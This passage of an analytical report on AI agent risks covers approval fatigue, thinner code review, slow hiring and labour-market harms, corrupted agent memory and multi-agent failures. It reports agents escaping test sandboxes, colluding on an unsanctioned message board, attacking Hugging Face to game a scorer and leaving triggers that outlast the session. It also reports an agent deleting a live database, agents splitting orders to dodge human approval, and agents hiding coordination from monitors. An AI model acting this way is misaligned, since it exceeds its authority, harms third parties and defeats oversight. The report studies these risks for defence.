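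*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A long run of approvals is therefore not reliable evidence of growing confidence in the agent. Many frameworks count human approval as a control, but an organisation that records only the number of approvals can't tell whether they reflect confidence or one of these other causes.

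### When a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

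The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The study's more cautious estimate is about 1.5-fold, which compares each developer's output before and after using AI and adjusts for company-wide changes. The increase was probably not just padding. The changes got larger on average, and working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

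Human review didn't keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers apparently did about as much careful reading as before, and most of the additional code was approved without comment or left to AI.

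He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden decline in code quality, although the code should have deteriorated if thinner checks simply led to worse work. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, but it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature.

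There are several possible explanations. The old reviews may have caught few serious errors, the automated reviewers may have replaced the human ones well enough, or the AI's code may have improved. The measures may also miss the damage. The merge rate depends on reviewers whose standards may have loosened. Reverts are better evidence, but developers only undo a change if they notice a problem, which may take longer than the study lasted. The study by He and colleagues had no data on failures that customers met or on how hard the code had become to maintain. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, which reverts would not show.

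The result is therefore evidence against a simple decline in quality, at least over the first ten months. It doesn't measure overreliance directly, because nobody knows how many of the silently approved changes were wrong. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, where the gains were largest.

Studies of other projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate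 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% when the analysis included only projects that were active throughout.

In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although reviewers would normally be warier of outsiders. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than human ones, although they also merged faster. Comment counts are an imperfect measure of human scrutiny, because review software wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

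### When more trust is warranted

The best reply to these concerns is that people should check an agent less as it becomes more reliable, because constant checking wastes time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the strongest evidence for this view. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

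Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A sensible supervisor would step in less often if the agent succeeded more often. But the evidence has weak points, because Claude itself judged whether the sessions had succeeded, the staff work for the company that makes it, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

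A reviewer's trust in an agent can become more warranted while the overreliance rate, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts, stays the same. A reviewer who accepts 80% of wrong outputs lets 40 errors through in 1,000 decisions when the agent is wrong 5% of the time, but only 8 when it is wrong 1% of the time, so the harm is a fifth as large. If the company then gives the agent five times as much work, the reviewer lets 40 errors through again.

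Warranted trust should also vary with the task, since an agent is unlikely to be equally good at everything. The developers in Wu's study reasonably gave agents somewhat more freedom in testing and documentation than in planning and security. But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much freedom they gave, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. This suggests that much of the trust depends on the developer's general attitude. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the variation fits neither explanation and some of it may come from individual developers judging particular tasks well. Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't compensate with more safeguards.

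In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This may be unavoidable, since approving every step is less practical when there are many, but it means people supervise least where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

Agents can also earn trust easily in software, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic makes this point itself, and notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it. The clerk with the invoice agent had months of correct payments, which were good evidence of how the agent handled honest invoices but not of how it would handle one written to deceive it.

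## Delayed and diffuse impacts

The clerk in the invoice case could have caught the fraud by checking one payment against the purchase orders. A clerk who checked everything would still miss other harms, either because no single decision looks wrong or because the damage hasn't happened yet. The 2024 list groups both under one heading, but delayed and diffuse harms have different causes and need different remedies.

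Chan and colleagues attribute delayed impacts to users giving agents long-term goals. An agent told to cut storage costs over five years might delete old backups, and nobody will notice until a server fails in year three. That harm is delayed but not diffuse, because everyone can see it once the server fails. Impacts become diffuse when agents are widely deployed. If pricing agents at many shops each add 1% to the price of food, shoppers lose money from the first day but cannot tell from a single receipt.

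Harm can be discovered late even when an agent's tasks are short. The invoice agent's tasks took minutes and the company lost its first £380 almost at once, but the fraud was discovered late. More frequent audits would have ended it sooner, whereas an audit of losses would have found nothing wrong with the storage agent in its first two years.

### A hiring agent that judges its own hires

A bias in the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined could become deeply entrenched, because the agent also assesses the people it hires.

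Suppose the agent scores applicants out of 100 and hires those who get at least 70. It takes ten points off anyone who has had a career break, although career breaks make no difference to how well people do this job. Applicants with a break therefore have to deserve 80 to be hired, so the weakest recruits with breaks are ten points better than the weakest without. A manager who appraised everyone independently might notice after a year or two that people with career breaks do surprisingly well, and might ask whether the company had required too much of them.

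In this company the agent also does the appraisals. It takes off the same ten points, so a recruit who deserves 80 gets 70, just as the agent predicted at the interview. The agent's predictions therefore look accurate, and the records contain no evidence of bias. The company has no appraisals of the people the agent wrongly turned away, who deserved between 70 and 80, because they work somewhere else. If the company then trains the agent on its appraisals, the agent will learn to keep making the deduction.

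### What one company can see

Now suppose that the agent selects 20% of applicants without a career break and 18% of equally good applicants with one. A company looking for this gap would normally choose a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no gap exists and detects a real gap of this size 80% of the time. The number of applicants it needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000.

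The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much selection varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap requires about four times as many applicants.

A company with 400 applicants per group each year would need 15 years to detect the gap reliably, and it would have replaced the agent several times by then. In a typical year it selects 80 people from one group and 72 from the other, but chance alone commonly moves the difference between two such counts by about 11. In roughly one year out of four, the group that the agent disfavours will have at least as many people selected as the other. A test of a single year's figures has about an 11% chance of detecting the gap.

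If twenty companies of this size pooled their figures, they would reach 6,000 applicants per group in about nine months, by which time about 120 people would have lost a place because of the bias. A single company working alone would take about 15 years to reach 6,000, and about 120 people would lose a place in that time too. If all twenty worked alone, the total would be about 2,400.

Pooling across companies helps only if their biases point the same way, since opposite biases cancel out. Older research found that discrimination varied a lot from firm to firm. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines whether language models, which share training data and methods, could change that. The researchers had models from ten providers choose which applicants to call back, and concluded that evaluating models one at a time is not enough to understand the risk across a labour market. The study used multiple-choice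 prompts rather than real vacancies, so it is still uncertain how far the shared biases affect actual hiring.

Shared judgements can also shut people out of many companies at once. An applicant to ten companies that each select 20% of applicants has about an 11% chance of being rejected by all ten if the companies decide independently. If all ten use agents that rank people identically, the chance is 80%. Each company still selects 20%, so even unlimited data from one of them would not show the change.

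### The dispute over junior jobs

The best-studied example of a possible diffuse harm is the decline in jobs for young workers. The evidence concerns AI in general, and much of it covers chat tools as well as agents. It is still useful here because economists disagree about the cause despite having far more data than any company will have about its own agent.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than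 if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The gap is not visible in the totals. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, and employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6%. The decline also came mainly from reduced hiring rather than job losses. An applicant whom a company would have hired in 2021 gets an ordinary rejection and has no reason to report an incident.

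Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim to estimate what AI caused. They also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then held other occupational features constant to see how much of the gap remained.

| Held constant | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
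| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Education makes the largest difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may hurt them because it is good at textbook knowledge. With all three factors held constant, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. They argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms have less reason to hire them. Occupations exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both together, the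 remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and it removed less than three points of the gap. Lambert and Schindler studied hiring relative to senior workers up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work up to June 2026. The later data could explain some of the disagreement if AI's effect is recent, and Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

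ChatGPT's release does not easily explain when junior hiring began to fall. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the fall to six months before the release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports an immediate drop in early-career hiring after the release in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and a 12% fall in employment over ten quarters. Companies probably could not have reorganised their work around a new chatbot quickly enough to cause the immediate drop, although they may have held back on hiring in anticipation.

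Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed occupations was back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall is not just a return to normal. The gap also kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and it is smaller among older workers. Remote work and interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

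Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead and found no spike. Infobae gives the rate for recent US graduates in summer 2026 as 7.3%, within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of the previous four summers. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was nearly two points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some link with remote work here too.

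The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a warehouse counts as employed, and young people's employment did grow in the less exposed occupations. Any harm would then appear in careers and earnings years later. Fairlie and Wu caution that graduates from 2027 onward could fare worse if companies use AI more intensively.

The French figures that the economist Antoine Bertheau discusses in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026) resemble the American payroll data. Since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, against 7.5% in the least exposed. In France, as elsewhere, comparing occupations by exposure can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026)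 describes both the size of the effect and the reasons for it as unresolved.

Hiring of young people in these occupations did change, and AI probably contributed, but there is no reliable figure for its share, partly because nobody collected the right data beforehand. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* notes that the US survey of people who lost their jobs doesn't ask whether AI was the cause. Goldman Sachs's economists had to infer it from the person's occupation, how widely their industry had adopted AI and whether the employer had abolished the post.

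### Corrupted memory

Delay can also arise inside a single agent, because many agents keep notes and consult them in later tasks. For example, a customer might persuade a support agent in March to record that refunds above £500 no longer need approval. In September, somebody asks for a £900 refund, and the agent looks up the note and pays. An investigator will find the same model and instructions that passed the company's tests in February, and the conversation that led to the note may no longer be on record.

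OWASP and TC260 both list this danger, but there is little evidence on how long its effects last. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which a panel of agents assessed job candidates over several rounds. For two rounds, one agent had instructions to favour a stereotype. The bias spread to the whole panel and remained after the instructions were removed, partly because the agents tended to conform to one another and stick to their earlier positions. The experiment shows that removing the source of a corruption may not undo it, but it ran for rounds rather than months, and the bias persisted through the panel's earlier judgements rather than stored notes.

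A company can check a single agent for corrupted memory by giving the same test cases to two copies, one with its current notes and one with none. Any consistent difference comes from the notes. Some differences will be useful, such as remembering a customer's address, so someone still has to read them. Chan and colleagues add that a user may start a new agent with an old one's memory, so records of what the old agent stored may have to outlast it.

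### How to find slow harms

Monitoring an agent in real time doesn't help much with delayed and diffuse harms because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a deployer has to recognise a problem as it happens. Real-time monitoring works for clear rules, such as spending limits. It can also work for some diffuse harms if the monitor combines information from many agents, for instance by checking whether the prices they set move together. For other harms, somebody has to plan a comparison before the agent starts work.

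A baseline is a record of how things stood beforehand, such as two or three years of selection rates for each group of applicants. Without one, a company that finds a gap between groups can't tell whether the agent created it or inherited it from the human recruiters. The choice of period matters because some changes are seasonal. Fairlie and Wu found that graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing June 2026 with the previous March would show a rise that happens every year. They also had to account for the pandemic, which fell in the middle of their data.

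Baselines also need a lot of data. To show that a two-point gap opened after they introduced the agent, the companies in the earlier example would need about 12,300 applicants per group from before and as many from after, because chance affects both measurements. For twenty companies, that is about a year and a half of records from each period.

With a staged rollout, a company introduces the agent in some offices first, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with the others. This separates the agent's effect from anything that affects all the offices at once, such as interest rates or a shift to remote work. Economists studying AI and jobs lack this advantage, because companies chose when to adopt AI, and early adopters differ from the others in many ways. Once every office has the agent, the comparison ends, so a six-month rollout will miss a harm that takes three years to appear.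 A company can keep a basis for comparison by permanently leaving a small share of decisions to people.

An auditor can send an agent 6,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except for a career break, and finish within days, which was never possible with human recruiters. At the screening stage, this removes the 15-year wait. But the auditor has to know which trait to vary, and invented applications can't show what happens in interviews or appraisals. To check appraisals, the company could have managers assess a random sample of recruits without seeing the agent's ratings. It could also have people interview some of the applicants the agent rejected, since the other checks give no information about them.

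Companies need to repeat audits because the agent's model, memory and applicants all change. But more tests produce more false alarms. With twenty independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the agent does no harm. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which few measures count, and treat results on the others as reasons to investigate further.

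Pooled reporting would require each company to submit only how many people in each group applied and how many it selected. Whoever combines the figures must compare the groups within each company first. Suppose one company selects 30% of applicants from each group and another selects 10%. The first gets 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, while the second gets 100 from A and 900 from B. Neither company favors a group, but adding their figures together would give selection rates of 28% for group A and 12% for group B.

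Sometimes one organisation already holds data from many firms. The payroll company ADP serves firms with more than 26 million US workers, and its data let Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month, as they announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labour platform that found a 2% fall in writing jobs and a 5.2% fall in writers' earnings four months after ChatGPT's release. The platform held the records of many separate clients. A deployer who sells one hiring agent to hundreds of companies would similarly hold all their records, and could probably detect a small bias within weeks. But it would have a commercial reason not to look, and Chan and colleagues worry that agents may subtly favour their developers, so an independent body would be a better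 choice to run the test.

### Whether the category is too loose

Delayed and diffuse impacts include bias in a hiring agent, job losses, higher prices, the effects of agents on how people talk to one another, and changes in market structure. They have no common cause, victim or remedy. A risk manager could reasonably object that the category is just a label for impacts nobody has noticed yet, and so cannot be managed.

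One way to test the complaint is to ask what someone would measure in each example, what they would compare it with and who could act on the result.

| Possible harm | Measure | Comparison | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Selection rate by group | Invented applications; pooled company figures | Deployer and employer |
| Corrupted memory | Answers to fixed test cases | A copy without stored notes | Deployer |
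| Higher prices from pricing agents | Prices across competing sellers | Markets without such agents | Competition authority |
| Fewer junior jobs | Hiring by age and occupation | Less exposed occupations, which differ in other ways | Governments, and employers in part |
| Effects on human relationships | No agreed measure | Few people untouched by agents, if use is wide | Unclear |

Only some delayed and diffuse impacts are hard to manage. Hiring bias and corrupted memory are as manageable as most entries in a risk register. Higher prices are manageable too, but not by the company that benefits from them. Effects on junior jobs are only partly manageable, because they can be measured well but are hard to trace to a cause. Effects on human relationships are mostly unmanageable.

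It seems safer to keep delayed and diffuse impacts as a separate category in the first assessment, because frameworks that have no heading for delay mostly leave out slow harms with no attacker behind them. It would be tidier, though, to drop the category and ask, for every other risk, how long a harm could stay hidden and how many cases someone would need to see before noticing it. Those questions affect how an organisation scores a risk, and they would improve an entry on fraud or lost skills as much as one on hiring. If the category is kept, it seems safer to admit a harm to the register only with a measure, a comparison and a date for the next check, because an entry that says only "possible long-term social effects" gives a company nothing to check.

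## Uninstructed actions and failures between agents

An uninstructed action is a significant action that nobody asked for and that exceeds the agent's authority, such as deleting a company's live database during a programming task. A biased hiring agent, by contrast, still does the job its owner gave it. Chan and colleagues' 2024 list has no entry for uninstructed actions.

Malicious use does not cover uninstructed actions because it requires a person who intends harm. Overreliance comes closest because it includes malfunctions, but an agent can wreck a system before anyone depends on it. The remaining categories concern how long a harm stays hidden and how many agents are involved, while a single agent can exceed its authority in seconds. The boat-racing program that circled for points was a milder case of uninstructed action because it could not affect anything outside its game.

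### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code, the flag. OpenAI gave each agent an isolated virtual computer and intended it to work alone, without the internet. The agents could all reach one shared service, which fetched software packages over its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company applied fewer safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do.

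Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these. Agents that were stuck exploited flaws in the shared service to get around their access limits, then used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where agents ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a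 limited amount of private data.

The agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym scores answers. Many already had the correct flag but had found it by a shortcut, and they inferred from the published description of the test that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' attack on another company did not raise their scores.

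Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. The agents joined because they expected the research to be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help them. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after noting that its instructions covered the test program and not an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

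OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small share used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on it once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in. Both figures matter when estimating how likely such an event is, because the chance that an agent joins an attack depends heavily on whether it has encountered agents that are already attacking.

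The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing important except where they note it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of how the behaviour began comes only from OpenAI. By that account, an agent left the first note for others during a training run in May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. When heavy use by agents crashed the shared service in early July, the people who handled the outage did not know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face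 had announced the intrusion.

Smaller incidents also show agents going beyond their instructions. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a cyber security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report commissioned by the Australian government, mentions two incidents from ordinary use. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, and an agent running on OpenClaw deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched. Both agents evidently already had the access they needed to do this.

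### A category of its own, or too much access

Many security specialists would classify all of this as a permissions problem, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. On this view, the fault lies with whoever gave it access. The guidance from the six cyber agencies partly follows this approach. It has a separate class for excess privilege but none for agents that exceed their authority, though its behaviour class would cover some of those cases. OWASP, by contrast, has a separate entry for rogue agents.

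The Replit and OpenClaw deletions support the permissions view, and so does a hypothetical case in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The agent does not behave strangely, but a second check before signing would have prevented the purchase.

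The permissions view explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents used access that nobody had given them. Some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown, and a review of permissions can list only known routes. A defender of the view could still reply that the shared service's own permissions were too broad, since hundreds of agents could write to it and it could reach the internet. OpenAI seems partly to agree, because it is building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access further.

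Permissions can also fail when an agent stays within them. The Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional retailer where one agent keeps the shelves stocked and another limits spending. When the spending agent starts to require the finance director's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase is permitted, although the company plainly wanted a person to review spending on that scale. Lowering the threshold to $5,000 would not solve the problem, because the agent could place orders of $4,999.

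In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list "acting outside authorisation" as a failure and trace it to the gap between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. New employees also misread instructions, but they know roughly how people behave at work and have something to lose if they ignore those norms. An agent knows a company's standards only if somebody supplies them, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

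OpenAI explains the break-in mostly by how its models were trained. They tended to reward hack, and this tendency grew during a training run that sometimes rewarded cheating. They seldom gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and they adopted goals from one another without much suspicion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company judged the break-in as much a failure of alignment (how far a model pursues what its developers intend) as of security.

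Galdon Clavell and colleagues' rule of splitting a risk that needs two different test methods offers one way to decide whether excess permissions and uninstructed action are separate risks. An auditor can test for excess permissions by listing everything the agent can reach and comparing the list with its task. To test for uninstructed action, the auditor has to watch the agent, for instance by giving it an impossible task and seeing whether it stops, asks for help or looks for a way round. An agent could pass either test and fail the other, so the two risks belong in separate entries. They also need different remedies. OpenAI's finding about impossible tasks suggests giving agents an acceptable way to report failure, which no permission setting would provide.

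Permissions should still come first, because a company can be much more certain of what its agent can access than of what the agent will try.

### Failures that no single agent contains

Wijk and colleagues think that the agents at OpenAI together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents with little of their budget left ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Hammond and colleagues had warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Anderson quotes, of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

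Anderson argues more broadly that safety in individual agents often fails to carry over to the groups they form. He acknowledges that the attack gives this claim limited support, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have amplified a fault that its members already had. He also expects rogue groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, since an ambitious agent has more reason to recruit others, although this group aimed only to pass a test.

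Failures between agents need no bad intent and no unusual ability. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report covers organisations that control all of their own agents, and describes six ways in which such systems fail. Its examples are invented:

1. Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents then buy the materials, rearrange the factory and book the lorries.
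2. Inter-agent communication failures: agents lose or misread information as they pass it on. An agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and the publicity agent announces that residents can use power as normal.
3. Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same model share its blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
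4. Conformity bias: agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors. A planning panel follows the first agent to speak and never considers trade shows.
5. Deficient theory of mind: an agent fails to allow for what the others know or are about to do. One agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, which kills the demand.
6. Mixed motive dynamics: each agent pursues its own target at the organisation's expense, as the retailer's stock and spending agents did.

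The report covers how to identify these failures and estimate their likelihood, but leaves each organisation to judge their severity. The entries overlap somewhat, because a communication failure can start a cascade. There is some evidence that such failures are common. In one study that the 2026 report cites, poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems.

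### Feedback loops

An error in a cascade travels in one direction, whereas in a feedback loop the effect of an agent's action comes back to it as new information, and its response adds to the effect. The retailer's two agents are in a feedback loop, since each new rule by the spending agent prompts a new evasion by the stock agent.

Loops can also form in a market. Reid and colleagues imagine many customers who each have an agent that finds the cheapest insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly and many agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Each agent has served its customer sensibly. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would slow the cycle, but one insurer can't impose that on a whole market.

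Agents can reinforce each other's errors through shared files, even without exchanging messages. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it was not real. The group already included models from different companies, which is a common recommendation for preventing shared errors.

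### Shared weaknesses

Companies often add a second agent to check the first, assuming the two will rarely make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a company accepts any answer that two such models agree on, it will let through about 60% of the cases where both are wrong. The figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so the second agent may still be worth its cost.

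Agents that share a blind spot can agree without communicating, whereas conformity requires contact, so the remedies differ. Using different models helps with a shared blind spot. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others, and varying which agent goes first, helps more with conformity.

Both causes were present at OpenAI, where most of the agents ran on one of two models from the same developer and the agents were reading one another's messages. The 90% participation rate in the attack doesn't show which cause was stronger. Many agents independently started looking for ways to cheat, which points to something shared in their training. The agent that stopped and then received a go-ahead points to influence from other agents. An experiment could separate the two causes by running the same models on the same impossible tasks with no way to communicate, and counting how many attack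 anything outside the test.

### Collusion

Agents collude when they coordinate in a way that serves their own goals and breaks their rules. The agents at OpenAI did this by helping one another with tasks they were supposed to do alone. In markets, the usual worry is collusion on price. Reid and colleagues distinguish three forms, which differ in how hard they are to detect. Agents may discuss prices openly, and a monitor that reads their messages can then catch them. They may hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Or they may not communicate at all, and each may learn from the others' prices that undercutting is unprofitable.

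The best evidence for this silent form comes from older pricing software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in places with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, even though the algorithms could not communicate with each other. Language-model agents have shown the same behaviour in simulations, but no one knows how often it happens in live markets.

Reid and colleagues conclude that the marketplace has to require monitoring from everyone, because companies usually profit when their agents collude. But if a developer trains agents by penalising whatever the monitor finds in their messages, the agents may learn to coordinate in ways that the monitor can't read.

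### Sub-agents after a stop order

Chan and colleagues worried in 2024 that stopping an agent might require stopping all of its sub-agents. In a system that one company controls, the main agent can pass on the order during an orderly shutdown. If somebody kills it because it has crashed or is misbehaving, it may never send the signal. Reid and colleagues also suggest limits that don't depend on the main agent, such as a ceiling on how many sub-agents can run at once and a fixed lifespan for each, so that a sub-agent the company has forgotten about eventually stops.

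During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents also set up automatic triggers that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. A stop procedure that counts only running agents would miss these triggers. Removing the message board didn't work for long. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company finished rebuilding the shared service on 8 July and the agents had a new board the same day, because whatever made them build the first one had not changed.

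Sub-agents also create problems while the main agent is still running. One agent can ask another to do something it isn't allowed to do itself, and the second may comply because it treats the request as approved. Companies can reduce this by giving each sub-agent less authority than the agent that started it and checking that authority again at each important action.

### Three tiers of control

All of these remedies assume that somebody can apply them. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. In singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as in an internal claims-processing system. In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared setting with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents deal with strangers on the internet,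 with no common authority.

The table shows what becomes difficult at each tier for four practices that organisations rely on.

| Practice | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing who caused an outcome | Possible if every agent has its own identity and the logs cover the whole chain | Each company's logs stop at its own boundary | Nobody can require an agent to have an identity |
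| Authorising actions | The company can change or withdraw authority at any step | The company can't undo a deal or recall data by itself | Nobody can shut down copies that have spread |
| Human oversight | Agents produce more decisions than people can review | No company sees the pattern across all the agents | Messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't read |
| Testing | The company can test the whole system together | It can't test other companies' agents without their help | Other agents can hide what they can do, and tests soon go out of date |

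A marketplace operator can restore much of what individual companies lose in the second column. It can issue identities, keep a log that no participant can alter, delay large transactions so that people have time to cancel them, and run joint tests. In the open tier, this depends on volunteers. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, which security researchers could link to only about 17,000 people. Reputation scores in such a population are unreliable because one person can supply all the favourable reviews. Reid and colleagues advise companies in this position to treat every unknown agent as hostile and to limit what their own agents can spend and do.

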